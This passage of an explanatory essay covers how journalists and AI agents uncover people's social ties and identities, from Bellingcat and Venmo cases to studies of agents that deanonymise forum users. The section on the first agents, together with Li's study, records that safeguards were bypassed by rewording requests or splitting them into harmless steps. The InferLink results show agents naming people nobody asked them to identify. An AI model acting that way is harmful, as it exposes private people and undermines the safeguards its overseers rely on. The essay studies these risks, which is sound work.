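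Coverage of the Skripal suspects exposed families more. RFE/RL's *Russian Wedding Photos Highlight Novichok Suspect's Security Ties* describes a joint investigation with Bellingcat into the family tree of Andrei Averyanov, the general who commanded a secretive GRU unit. The New York Times had already reported that Chepiga attended the wedding of Averyanov's daughter in 2017, and the family tree led reporters to posts that helped them work out when and where it took place. Chepiga appeared in videos posted by guests and in photographs posted by two wedding websites, so the reporters could place him there without any posts from him or Averyanov.

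The tie to the commander cast doubt on Chepiga's claim that he sold nutritional supplements. But the evidence came from a wedding, and the report also revealed that a child of Chepiga's had taken part in the ceremony, though RFE/RL left out the child's name. The seating plan included the name "Aleksandr Petrov", but the reporters said they could not establish whether Mishkin had attended.

BBC News' *Skripal attack* went further into the family of one suspect, Mishkin. Its Russian service searched social media for people from his village and within two hours found four who remembered him from school, which was useful corroboration. The article also gave his parents' names, ages and former employer, and mentioned a flat his mother still owned, though none of these details helped to show who had travelled to Salisbury.

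### Friends lists on a payment app

In May 2021 a newspaper mentioned that President Joe Biden had sent his grandchildren money through Venmo, a payment app. BuzzFeed News' *We Found Joe Biden's Secret Venmo* describes how reporters found his account in less than ten minutes. His payments were private and he had fewer than ten friends on the app, but Venmo did not let users hide their friends lists. The reporters used his list to find his wife's account, nearly a dozen relatives, senior officials and all of those people's contacts.

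The strongest reason to publish was that the flaw affected every user. BuzzFeed News had spoken to survivors of domestic abuse who suspected that former partners were tracking them through Venmo, and to therapists whose friends lists showed who their clients were. After the story about President Biden's account, Venmo added a setting to hide the list. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thought the story had finally pushed the company to act.

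The reporters withheld all usernames and contacted the White House first, and someone removed the president's friends on the app before the story appeared. His grandchildren had less protection, because some of them could be found on the app and the story gave strangers a reason to look. Before publication, one stranger had already sent requests to at least two relatives, asking them to get the president to give him money.

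The new setting had not solved the problem four years later. In March 2025, WIRED reported on the Venmo accounts of two senior White House officials, Michael Waltz and Susie Wiles. Waltz, the national security adviser, had just mistakenly added a journalist to a group chat about air strikes. Gizmodo's *Trump's National Security Advisor Left His Venmo Friends Public* repeated WIRED's count of 328 people on his friends list. CBS News' *Mike Waltz's Venmo account showed his contacts* confirmed from screenshots that they included journalists, members of Congress and serving soldiers.

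Waltz's job made this a fair subject for reporting, because a foreign intelligence service could have used the list to choose whom to impersonate. Most of the 328 people on it did not hold a job like his. CBS News described them mainly by occupation, which was enough to show the danger.

A name on such a list is also weak evidence of friendship. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Move over Signalgate, let's talk Venmogate* says the names probably came from the contacts in Waltz's phone. A reporter may be listed because of one call years earlier. The list could therefore expose a real source, or cast suspicion on an official who never leaked anything.

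NOTUS's *The People Running the Government Are Letting It All Hang Out* shows how many people one friends list can lead to. Over about a week, reporters at NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, followed friends lists to more than 50 members of Congress and more than three dozen administration officials and nominees. Rent payments revealed who lived with whom. One lawmaker had included her home address in a public payment to a cleaner, where it stayed for more than a year until NOTUS asked her office about it. Once the address was gone, this was worth reporting as a warning. The article also reported a congressman's payment to his sister for a concert, but readers learned nothing from it about how he did his job.

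### When a crowd picks the wrong man

In June 2020 millions of people watched a video of a cyclist on a Maryland trail attacking young people who were putting up posters about the killing of George Floyd. The police asked the public for help but at first gave the wrong date. BBC News' *Internet sleuths name wrong man in police appeal* reports that a fitness app showed a local marketing executive on the trail on the mistaken date. The record was accurate, but he had been working at home on the day of the attack. Strangers threatened him and posted his address, and police had to patrol the area around his home.

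The crowd's evidence would have been weak even with the right date, because it would also have fitted everyone else who used the trail that day. Bellingcat repeatedly tried to disprove its match between Mishkin and "Petrov", while the people who spread the cyclist's name mostly stopped at the first person who fitted.

Others falsely accused a retired police officer and targeted him through his relatives. The Spokesman-Review's *Internet vigilantes falsely link ex-officer to teens' attack* reports that strangers emailed his wife and telephoned his 74-year-old mother. Some posts endangered his son and other relatives in the police and fire services. The family ties were accurate, so one wrong identification harmed his relatives too. Police later charged a third man.

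### Facebook limits Graph Search

In 2013 Facebook introduced Graph Search, which answered questions that keyword search could not, such as which people in one state liked a particular band. Cox, in *Facebook Quietly Changes Search Tool Used by Investigators, Abused By Companies*, adds that it could show places visited by two specific users. It covered only what users had made visible to the searcher, but it could bring together items that nobody would have found by scrolling. In Hartzog and Stutzman's terms, it gave search visibility to information that had been obscure. Vardanyan (2019) writes that tools built on Graph Search had helped journalists identify links between people. One of those tools was StalkScan.

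Privacy activists had objected from the start that the feature was "creepy" and could help stalkers (Lever, 2019, *Amid privacy firestorm, Facebook curbs research tool*). Companies also abused it. Michael Bazzell, who trained investigators, said on his podcast that some users sent his Facebook lookup tool thousands of requests a minute to build databases.

In early June 2019, Facebook switched off several of the functions without announcing it. A spokesperson said that most people searched by keyword and that the company wanted to improve keyword search. Outside researchers suspected other motives. One linked the change to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of users, and thought Facebook might also be tired of outside scrutiny.

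In *How Facebook's sudden change hinders human rights investigations*, Dubberley (2019) wrote that researchers had used Graph Search to find videos of a Libyan commander carrying out or ordering executions. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for him based largely on social media material. Dubberley, who managed a verification team at Amnesty International, also credited the tool with evidence of crimes against the Rohingya in Myanmar and of the bombing of a Syrian hospital. A Bellingcat researcher was investigating air strikes in Yemen when the searches stopped working.

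These are accounts of individual cases, and the investigators did not count the inquiries that failed afterwards. In its statement, Facebook gave no figure for how much stalking or mass collection the change would prevent. Still, the limit applied to everyone, so it stopped war crimes researchers as well as stalkers.

The loss of Facebook search also affected investigators unevenly. Henk van Ess, an investigator who worked with Bellingcat, repaired his search tools five times, and Facebook disabled them within about two hours each time. He found other workarounds and put them behind a password for people he had vetted, which gave reporters who knew him an advantage. BuzzFeed News reported that he received many requests from people investigating war crimes, corruption and other subjects.

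Some critics wanted a more selective limit. About 200 journalists and researchers had signed a letter, drafted before the change, that asked Facebook for a "safe harbor" for public-interest work. Dubberley said that Amnesty did not oppose better privacy but objected to Facebook removing whole functions without consultation. A selective limit would have required Facebook to decide who counted as a journalist.

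### Tests for investigating a person

Newsrooms have their own rules for these decisions, separate from any legal exemptions for journalism. The BBC's 2025 editorial guidelines (*Section 7 Privacy*) require any infringement of privacy while gathering material to be proportionate. If a person has not consented, the public interest must outweigh the intrusion, and a greater intrusion needs a greater public interest. Reporters should normally cover a public figure's private behaviour only if it is unlawful or anti-social, or if it raises broader public issues.

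A reporter must also establish that the tie exists. Bellingcat checks each source against others, and it values old leaked databases partly because nobody can alter those copies after a person becomes news. This checking works only if the sources are independent, because two websites that copied the same mistaken record provide only one piece of evidence.

The tests are most useful when a reporter applies them to each tie separately. Suppose Nora certifies that a dam is safe and Tomas owns the firm that repaired it. Their relationship is a conflict of interest that the people living below the dam should know about. The reporter may use Edith's obituary to confirm the relationship, after checking that "Tom" is Tomas, but has no reason to publish the names of Nora's cousins or mention her friendship with Ilse.

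Proportionality is harder to judge during the research, because a reporter often cannot tell in advance which tie will matter. RFE/RL and Bellingcat knew about the wedding from the earlier newspaper report, but they had to examine the general's family before they found pictures of Chepiga there. The BBC's *Section 07 Privacy*, in an edition archived in 2011, already required proportionate gathering, and the BBC's 2018 article still included the flat owned by Mishkin's mother.

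## 2023–2025: language models infer traits and begin to search

Reporters could draw conclusions from a wedding post or a payment note because they understood the words. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could make similar inferences from text. They collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked nine models to guess eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, income, location, place of birth and relationship status. The researchers created the answer key by spending about 112 hours reading the same comments and noting every trait they could work out.

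GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the key 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses did in 95.2% of cases. It scored 97.8% on sex, 91.5% on relationship status, 86.2% on location and 62.5% on income. The researchers estimated that models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and worked 240 times faster.

These figures measure agreement with a human reader, and only on traits the reader felt fairly sure about. The answer key covered 1,066 of the 4,160 possible answers for 520 people and eight traits, or about a quarter. The test did not score guesses about the rest, so it doesn't show how often a model would make up an income for somebody who had left no clue. Relationship status doesn't identify a person's partner, and the high score on it came from mostly easy cases. The researchers had rated 150 of the 168 relationship labels as 1 or 2 on a five-point scale of difficulty.

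### Why the evidence no longer had to be structured

Earlier programs that guessed traits from text had to learn from examples, such as many posts by people of known age, and each new trait required new ones. Staab and colleagues found only one commonly used source of such data in English, a yearly competition whose datasets covered one to three traits, usually gender and age. A language model needs only the comments and an instruction, and it can also use general knowledge from its training. When one commenter complained about waiting at an intersection "for a hook turn", GPT-4 placed them in Melbourne because the city is known for that manoeuvre.

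Suppose Nora, the invented hydrologist, writes under a pseudonym: "Boiler man's coming Thursday, so T. is working from home and I'm up to my knees in the Wharfe reading gauges as usual." A model could reason as follows:

- The Wharfe is a river in Yorkshire, so the writer probably works in the north of England.
- Someone who reads river gauges "as usual" probably does it for a living, which suggests hydrology or a related field.
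- That kind of job often requires a degree and suggests a rough range of income.
- T. is staying in for a repair, so T. probably lives with the writer, as a partner, a relative or a flatmate.

Each inference is less certain than the one it builds on. The income estimate depends on the guess about the job, and the job could be a student placement. GPT-4's scores drop in the same order, from location to occupation (71.6%) to income, although the test had only 40 income labels.

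Deleting the obvious clues gives only partial protection. Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to remove places, names, organisations, dates, numbers and even words such as "husband" from the comments. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. In Nora's comment, a tool like this would delete "Wharfe" but probably leave "boiler man", which still suggests Britain.

A specially trained model can infer some traits more accurately than a general one. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson trained a small model on labelled Reddit posts. It chose the right one of five age bands 66% of the time, against 41% for GPT-4o on a smaller sample, though GPT-4o did slightly better on gender. The researchers still chose GPT-4o for their main study, partly because they could ask it about traits for which nobody had collected examples.

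### The first agents that searched

Staab and colleagues supplied the comments, so their models didn't have to find anything. The chat assistants of the time were poor at finding material on private individuals. In 2024, Ozer, Lima and Karabiyik tested four of them in *Generative AI and Open-Source Intelligence*. The assistants could find news and articles about a person but could not reach social media pages. All four would work with a page's contents once the researchers pasted them in, so a human still had to collect the material.

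In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues also automated the collection of personal information. Spear phishing is email fraud that uses personal details to win a particular recipient's trust. The researchers recruited 101 people in and around universities, who expected targeted marketing emails. For about half of them, an agent built on GPT-4o searched the web, usually stopping after two to five sources, and wrote a profile of each person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then used the profile to write an email.

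The researchers judged 88% of the profiles accurate and useful. Another 8% described the right person but contained little of use, and 4% described somebody else. They graded at most 51 profiles, so 4% is one or two people. The participants had also stated their university and field, which helped the agent find the right person even when the name was common. A stranger who started with only a name would make more mistakes.

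When the researchers compiled four similar profiles by hand, each took about 23 minutes. The automated process cost about four cents per person, including the email. Of the people who received a fully automated email, 54% clicked the link, compared with 12% for an ordinary phishing email. Human experts also got 54% of recipients to click, but they sent everyone in their group the same general message about research jobs. The equal click rates therefore don't show that the agent could research a person as well as a human investigator.

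The agent collected social ties as a by-product. The paper includes part of a profile of one of its authors, which lists colleagues from a personal website. Heiding and colleagues wanted such names because an email that mentions a collaborator is more convincing, but they graded each profile as a whole and did not count the ties the agent found or missed.

### How much web access adds

In *When LLMs Go Online* (USENIX Security 2025), Kim, Song and colleagues measured the effect of web access directly. They used commercial models from July 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash). They compared each model without web access, with access to search results, and with the ability to also open pages and follow links.

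The first task was to collect contact details for computer science professors at ten leading universities, given only the universities' names. The GPT-4o agent that could open pages listed 570 professors and found email addresses for 95.9% of them and phone numbers for 71.4%. The researchers asked for each professor's details five times and counted an item as found if any of the five answers was right, so a single attempt would have done somewhat worse. When the agent had only search results, it often mixed up different professors' details because the short excerpts ran them together.

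Kim and colleagues then asked the agents to list the students in the laboratories of 50 of these professors. This tested tie recovery, since supervisors and students work together. The GPT-4o agent that could open pages reached 99% on both precision and recall. Claude scored above 90% on both, but it found no student list on a tenth of the professors' sites. It tended to stop if no link was clearly labelled, while GPT-4o opened unclear links to check.

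These very high scores are for an easy kind of tie. The professors had published the lists themselves, and the same lists served as the answer key. The agent had to find the right page and copy the names. It did not have to infer an unstated relationship or decide whether two pages referred to the same person.

The other two tasks used personal details to deceive people. In one, the models wrote social media posts in the names of 50 professors. Three language models then judged whether each professor could have written the post. For a harmless message recommending research on AI, the judges accepted 93.9% of GPT-4o's posts when it could browse pages and 75.5% when it had no web access. Human reviewers agreed with these judgments on more than 90% of a sample, but nobody compared the posts with the professors' real ones.

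In the other, the models wrote phishing emails to 60 volunteers, starting with only an email address for each. Search raised the share who said they would click from 10% to 20% for GPT-4o, and from 21.7% to 26.7% for Claude. The most effective version, which seemed to come from someone at a different institution, reached 46.7%. These figures come from a survey, not real clicks, and the volunteers knew an agent had searched for them.

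The volunteers' answers also varied with their jobs. No more than 12.1% of academics said that an email contained nothing accurate about them. Among people in other jobs, as many as 40.7% said this, even about emails written with the help of search. Universities publish far more about their members than most employers do, so tests on professors and students overstate what the same agents could have learned about most private individuals.

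Safeguards had an uneven effect. Gemini refused to collect the contact details or write the phishing emails. Without web access, GPT-4o and Claude refused to write emails that asked for money or login details, but they wrote most of them once they could search. Heiding and colleagues similarly found that their models never refused to research a person. Most refused to write a "phishing email", but a small change of wording was enough to get one. The researchers suggest that safety training works less well when a model acts as an agent.

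### AutoProfiler

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system that automates the whole process of profiling pseudonymous accounts. It divides the work among four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The Strategist decides what to do next. The Retriever downloads the account's posts, and the Extractor infers personal facts from them. The Summarizer combines the new facts with the existing profile and resolves contradictions.

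AutoProfiler's agents work through about ten posts at a time and record each fact with its evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5. In one example, a user consoles somebody whose father has died and adds, "I lost mine at a young age". AutoProfiler records the death of the user's father as a fact about the family.

The system has no single accuracy figure because the researchers had a different kind of ground-truth data for each group of accounts. The version Du and colleagues published in 2026 added researchers and doctoral students to the original groups.

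| Accounts | What counted as correct | Result with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 very active Reddit users | Two researchers agreed with the inferred fact | 100% of sampled facts with a confidence of 4 or 5 |
| 100 celebrities on Twitter | GPT-4 could name the celebrity from the profile | 92% |
| 120 researchers and doctoral students on Twitter | The fact matched their public web pages | 88% for researchers, 90% for students |
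| 300 invented users | The inferred trait matched the assigned one | 76% to 95%, depending on the trait |

Across the five original models, accuracy on the celebrities ranged from 85% to 92%. The researchers masked names, places, organisations, events and numbers in the tweets, and AutoProfiler built a profile from what remained. They then gave GPT-4 the profile, told it the person was famous and asked for a name. This worked because GPT-4 had already learned a lot about famous people. It has no such information about Nora, so it could not name her from a similar profile. The results for doctoral students are a better guide to ordinary people, though students who use their real names and maintain a homepage are also easy to check.

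AutoProfiler produced an average of 86 facts per Reddit user. Relationships, including family, marital status and friends, accounted for 19.1% of the facts, which would be about 16 for an average user. Only background, such as education and work, had a larger share. In the paper's examples, the facts show that a tie exists, as with the father who died, but don't identify the other person. Fewer than 5% of the users had disclosed a direct identifier such as a name or phone number.

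With GPT-4, AutoProfiler correctly inferred the relationship status of the invented users 89.6% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the method of Staab and colleagues, which gives the same model all the text at once. When the researchers replaced a tenth of each user's comments with other people's, AutoProfiler's accuracy on relationship status fell only to 88.2%. This test did not cover the worse mistake of profiling the wrong person altogether.

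With GPT-4, profiling a Twitter user took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59. Doing the same by hand took the researchers about an hour, which they valued at $30. They deliberately left out a component that would attach names to accounts. Instead, they searched LinkedIn by hand for the ten Reddit users whose profiles seemed most identifying. The inferred facts narrowed the candidates to five or fewer for each user, and to a single person in one case. Even a single candidate could be the wrong person, because the Reddit user may not be on LinkedIn. Agents that carried out this last step themselves appeared in 2026.

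### Likes and follows as evidence

AutoProfiler used only what people had written, but Yu and colleagues also gave their model likes and follows. They asked 262 people to spend at least five minutes on a simulated social network where all the other users were bots. GPT-4o then wrote a report on each of the 218 who agreed to one, guessing their gender, age, region and personality.

GPT-4o correctly inferred gender for 78% of the 218 people and age band for 43%, and it tended to guess too young. The paper concludes that network interactions significantly improve inference about a person, but the evidence for this is weak. GPT-4o had scored 76% and 41% in the earlier check on 100 single Reddit posts, and with samples this small, a difference of two points could easily be chance.

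More active participants tended to rate the guesses as more accurate, but the correlation was only 0.093, so activity accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the ratings. The trend disappeared among people with more than 25 interactions, many of whom had liked posts in quick bursts.

The researchers counted posts and comments as interactions too, so more active participants had often given the model more text to read. Because the other users were bots, the accounts a participant followed could reveal their interests but not their friends. David Garcia's work on Friendster, which used real contact lists, is much better evidence that a person's ties reveal their traits.

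### Rebuilding a graph from stories

In *Can an LLM Induce a Graph?*, Yousuf, Khatri and colleagues (2025) directly tested how well language models recover social ties. They used two fictional intelligence cases written to train analysts. Each character has a short paragraph of biography, and the ties between characters are implied, for example by a shared activity or affiliation. Two annotators checked all the ties by hand, which gave the researchers a complete answer key.

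In each test, the researchers gave a model a set of paragraphs, and it had to work out which characters had ties to one another and which had none. The researchers varied the number of ties, the amount of text between connected characters, and the shape of the network. Some tests contained separate pairs, others one person with several contacts, and others groups in which everyone had a tie to everyone else.

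GPT-4o rarely invented ties, but it missed many real ones even in short texts. It missed more in texts longer than about 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, while its precision stayed high.

| Model | Length at which results began to decline | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 2,000 tokens | Very high | Low |
| Gemini 2 | About 2,500 tokens | Moderate | High |
| Llama 3 | About 1,800 tokens | High | Moderate |
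| Mistral 7B | Under 1,000 tokens | Low | Low |

OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, did about as well as GPT-4o on short texts and worse on texts over 2,000 tokens. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not help either.

To summarise the errors, Yousuf and colleagues defined a score called memory drift, which runs from 0 for a perfect answer to 1 for the worst:

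drift = 1 − (2 × ties found − 0.5 × ties invented − ties missed) / (2 × true ties)

A negative fraction counts as zero. Suppose a text contains six of Nora's ties, and a model finds three and invents none. The fraction is (6 − 3) / 12 = 0.25, so the drift is 0.75. If the model finds only two, the fraction is (4 − 4) / 12 = 0 and the drift is 1, the same as if it had found nothing. A model with a bad drift score can therefore still produce a short list of ties that are all correct, which could be all a stalker needs.

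The formula also penalises a missed tie twice as heavily as an invented one. That may suit an analyst who fears missing a conspirator and can check each lead. But an invented tie is worse for a stranger whom the model wrongly connects to Nora.

GPT-4o found the largest share of ties in groups where everybody was connected, but it also invented more ties there. Its results for these groups declined more slowly with length, probably because each tie offers clues to the others. The pairs came from the edges of the network, where characters had few other contacts. If the same pattern holds in real data, a model would find Nora's circle of colleagues more easily than a single old friend who knows nobody else in her life.

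This test left out much of what an investigator has to do. The models received all the relevant text, so they did not have to search. Each paragraph already belonged to one known character, so the models did not have to decide whether "Tom" and "Tomas" were the same person. The writers had also planted clues in the stories for trainees to find, whereas two real people may be close friends without leaving any clues.

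The models in this test are now old, and AutoProfiler suggests that part of the problem with length came from giving them everything at once. It keeps a condensed list of facts instead of the full text, so it could process a user with 1,530 comments. When Du and colleagues switched off this memory, accuracy on relationship status for the invented users fell from 89.6% to 65.2%. That test covered traits, and reconstructing ties may not benefit as much.

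Using all four agents also improved results more than switching from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which was released in 2025. On the celebrity test, the Extractor alone identified 72% of people with GPT-4 and 75% with GPT-5. With all four agents, the system identified 92% and 95%. GPT-5's training data may have helped it, because the model came out after the researchers had collected the tweets. Agents in 2026 used stronger models and could decide which pages to read, while AutoProfiler was limited to one account's posts.

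## 2026: agents identify people and assemble profiles

In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published 1,250 interviews in which professionals told an AI interviewer how they used AI at work. It had removed names and other direct identifiers. But 125 of the interviewees were scientists, and it is hard to explain how AI helps with a research project without describing the project.

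In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available models with web search on 24 of the scientists' interviews and linked six of them to specific published works. Li needed only a few plain-language prompts and got past the models' safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking steps.

Linking an interview to a published work does not always identify the interviewee, because many papers have several authors. Li could single out one person in only some of the six cases. But an author list also shows who worked together, so even an uncertain identification reveals working ties around the interviewee. Li counted the interviews linked to published works but did not count these ties.

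Other teams ran agents on the same interviews. Lermen and colleagues chose 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Their agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine to be correct. Ko, Jeong and colleagues ran a different agent on the scientists' interviews and confirmed six names (*From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, 2026). One interviewee had described a philosophy of research in nearly the same words as a public profile.

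*AgentDoxx* (2026) covers all 1,250 interviews, most of them with people who are not scientists. Its searches returned a person's name in 61 cases, a business in three and the published dataset itself in 60. The researchers repeated those last 60 searches and got 11 more names, for a total of 72, or about 6% of the interviews. Each name still had to pass several rounds of checks.

The dataset did not include a list of correct identities, so every team had to judge its own results by comparing the transcript with the candidate's public record. Lermen and colleagues rejected two names this way because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. But this check does not catch a wrong candidate who happens to fit, such as a colleague in the same laboratory who uses the same methods. Agreement between two teams working independently would be better evidence, but Ko and colleagues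 could not tell whether their six people were the same as Li's six, because neither team had disclosed any identities.

The choice of interviews also affects the rate. Nine is 27% of the 33 scientists whose interviews gave the agent the most to work with, but 7% of all 125 scientists.

### An agent with a summary and a search engine

In a February 2026 paper, Lermen and colleagues measured how accurately an agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The researchers already knew who these users were because each had linked to their own LinkedIn page. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed the names, handles and links that would have revealed their identity. The agent then used the summary to search the open web for the person.

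The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each search cost between $1 and $4. The researchers estimate that the same work could take a human investigator hours, but they didn't time it.

The agent did much worse on people who had written about less distinctive things. Of 36 Reddit users who had posted their LinkedIn pages on a careers forum for CV advice, it named nine correctly and one wrongly. Many of the 36 had discussed software jobs in general terms, without mentioning an employer or a project. Of 25 Reddit users on academic forums whose usernames contained their real names, it named 13 correctly and five wrongly. By this pattern, a hydrologist like Nora who writes about one particular river would be easier to find than a programmer who complains about job interviews.

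In these searches, the agent used social ties only as clues, drawn from the colleagues' names left in the summaries. The researchers scored whether the agent named the right person, but not what it inferred about anyone's relationships.

### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

Tests on the open web can't separate the agent's contribution to the success from the search engine's, so Lermen and colleagues built a second system that worked on fixed collections of accounts. In the main test, the system started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Anyone who knows a person's name and wants to read what they write under a pseudonym faces the same task.

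The system works in four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model condenses each account's posts into a short biography.
2. **Search.** A program turns each biography into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It keeps the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. **Reason.** A cheap language model picks the most likely of the 100, or none. A stronger model then examines that one pair more carefully.
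4. **Calibrate.** The stronger model states how confident it is, and the system reports only matches above a chosen level. A stricter level gives fewer names but more reliable ones.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix attack, adapted to professional details | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

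At 99% precision, the full system found about 445 of the 987 people and made four or five mistakes. The older method found one person. Most of the gain at this precision came from the reasoning stage. Embeddings can find a hundred programmers with similar careers, but picking the right one requires comparing details, such as the year each changed jobs.

The 0.1% is a slightly unfair measure of the older method, which had singled out 99% of records when it was given film ratings already arranged in columns. Here the researchers had to reduce each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as a skill or an employer. The method failed more because so little of a forum account fits into columns than because of the matching itself.

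A test on Reddit film forums gave both methods the same titles, ratings and dates, which a language model had extracted from ordinary comments. The task was to match 9,781 users' posts on a large film forum with their posts on smaller ones. Even the new system matched only 8.5% of the users at 90% precision. The share rose with the number of films a user had mentioned in both places, from 3.1% for one film to 48.1% for ten or more.

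The researchers also split the histories of 5,000 Reddit users in two, with a year's gap between the halves, and tried to match each earlier half to the later one among 10,000 candidates. The best version found 67.3% of the matches at 90% precision and 38.4% at 99%. It ranked its proposed matches in a tournament, in which a language model repeatedly compared two of them and chose the more plausible. A tournament needs many targets, so it would suit an organisation that wanted to unmask a whole forum, but not someone stalking one person.

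A larger pool of candidates protected people less than one might expect. When the pool on Hacker News grew from 1,000 accounts to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell only from 68.3% to 55.2%. Recall fell by roughly nine percentage points with each tenfold increase. If that trend continued, the system would still find about 45% of people among a million candidates and 27% among 100 million. The last figure deserves little weight because a pool of that size is more than a thousand times larger than the largest one tested.

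### Why the test profiles were easier

People who link a Hacker News account to a LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, so they may freely mention an employer, a home town or a conference talk. Those details remain in their old posts after the link is deleted. The split Reddit accounts were easier to match for a different reason. Both halves came from one person using one account, whereas someone with a secret second account may use it to discuss entirely different topics.

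The Reddit users in the time-split test had also each written at least 200 comments over at least three years, with at least 100 in each half. Someone who opens an account to ask two questions about a violent partner leaves far less evidence.

Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for ordinary users. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still hold for those users, because a well-calibrated system should abstain when a profile is vague. That is plausible, but precision would still fall as the system found fewer people. Suppose it correctly identifies 450 of 1,000 incautious people and makes 20 wrong guesses, which is a precision of 96%. If it correctly identifies only 50 of 1,000 cautious people and still makes 20 wrong guesses, its precision is 71%.

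The models may also have seen some of these posts during training. The researchers suspect that Hacker News and Reddit are in most training data, but LinkedIn profiles are not. Letting the model reason for longer raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%, so memory alone probably does not explain the results.

### When most people have no match

In the main tests, every person had an account waiting to be found. Outside a test, many people whom a stranger looks up have no second account at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what this does to precision. With shorter symbols, it is:

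precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

Here π is the share of targets who have a true match in the pool. Among those targets, T is the share the system matches correctly, and F is the share it matches to the wrong account. N is the share of targets without a true match whom the system matches to an account anyway. The fraction is the number of correct names divided by the number of all names the system gives.

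A hypothetical run of the system on 10,000 people, with assumed values of T = 0.45, F = 0.02 and N = 0.01, shows the effect.

| Share with a true match (π) | Correct matches | Wrong account, though a match existed | Wrong account, no match existed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,500 | 200 | 0 | 96% |
| 10% | 450 | 20 | 90 | 80% |
| 1% | 45 | 2 | 99 | 31% |

The system is equally good in all three rows. In the last one, only 100 people have a match and 9,900 do not, so with a 1% error rate among the 9,900, false matches outnumber correct ones by more than two to one. To restore 90% precision without losing correct matches, the system could make only about three errors among the 9,900.

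Lermen and colleagues report that, on the split Reddit accounts, their system could find at least 9% of the people who had a match, at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 had one. They conclude that the method works in hard real-world settings.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. If one target in 10,000 has a match and the system finds 9% of those matches, 90% precision allows only about one false match per million people. The researchers tested about 5,000 people without a match, so the 90% figure must come from a confidence level at which the system made no errors on any of them. That sample is too small to establish a rate of one in a million. If the system actually made one false match per 10,000 people, the same test would more likely than not have shown no errors, but precision would be about 8%. The researchers warn that their estimates vary widely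 when matches are this rare.

### Names that nobody asked for

In all these tests, the researchers wanted the agent to name someone. Ko and colleagues also examined whether an agent would identify people while doing another task.

The researchers first tested agents on a version of the Netflix attack. They took 1,000 subscribers from the original dataset, altered a few of each person's ratings and dates, and asked agents to find the matching record. GPT-5 received only general instructions in plain language, though it could write and run its own code. Given eight films, it identified 99.0% of the subscribers, barely better than the original method. Given only two, it identified 79.2%, compared with 56.0% for the original method.

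The 56.0% comes from a version of the old method that tolerated date errors of up to 14 days, although the researchers had shifted dates by up to 21 days. With a tolerance of 21 days, the old method reached 60.2%, which is the fairer comparison. The advantage also depended on the model, as Claude 4.5 found 53.3%, fewer than the old method, because it often left several plausible candidates unresolved. The pool of 1,000 was a tiny fraction of the full dataset and always contained a correct answer.

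For the main experiment, the team created a benchmark called InferLink. Each case has two tables of ten invented people, one with identifiers and one without, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share details such as which products somebody buys or when they start work. The researchers kept the tables the same and changed only the request. In some versions the user asked an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, and in others the user asked for anyone who appeared in both tables or for one particular customer.

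| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find this customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |

The percentages show how often the agent identified the person who was in both tables. Claude 4.5 did so in about three quarters of the cases where nobody had asked it to identify anyone. For example, a manager might give an agent an anonymous staff survey and a list of race results, ask whether runners are happier at work, and also be told that respondent seven is Nora.

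The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that required both tables, so the job involved some comparison of people. It did not require identifying anyone, though, since GPT-5 completed 87% of the ordinary analyses and identified the person in only 13%.

An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude's rate on ordinary analysis from 77% to 7%, while its task completion rate fell only from 97% to 92%. On requests about a particular customer, though, Claude's completion rate fell from 99% to 45%, while GPT-5's fell from 87% to 82%.

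The people in InferLink are invented, so the correct answers are known, but its ten-row tables with one overlap are much simpler than real records. Ko and colleagues therefore added cases with real people. From a set of search histories that the internet company AOL had released without names in 2006, they picked 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access produced ten names that the researchers could corroborate. Because the team had selected promising histories, ten out of 40 is not a success rate for AOL users in general.

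They also tried 30 ChatGPT conversations from their own research group. The agent named one person, and this time the researchers could check the answer properly, because at most 12 people could have written the conversations. Attaching a name to a search history or chat log links that person to every question in it about illness, debt or a lawsuit. All of these tests scored agents on naming people, but none scored them on finding the ties between people.

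### Profiles that cite their evidence

A profile makes a name more useful to an investigator or a stalker. Earlier programs such as AutoProfiler could build a profile from a person's posts, but a reader could not easily tell which posts had led to which conclusion. Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tried to make that connection traceable in *GraphProfiler*.

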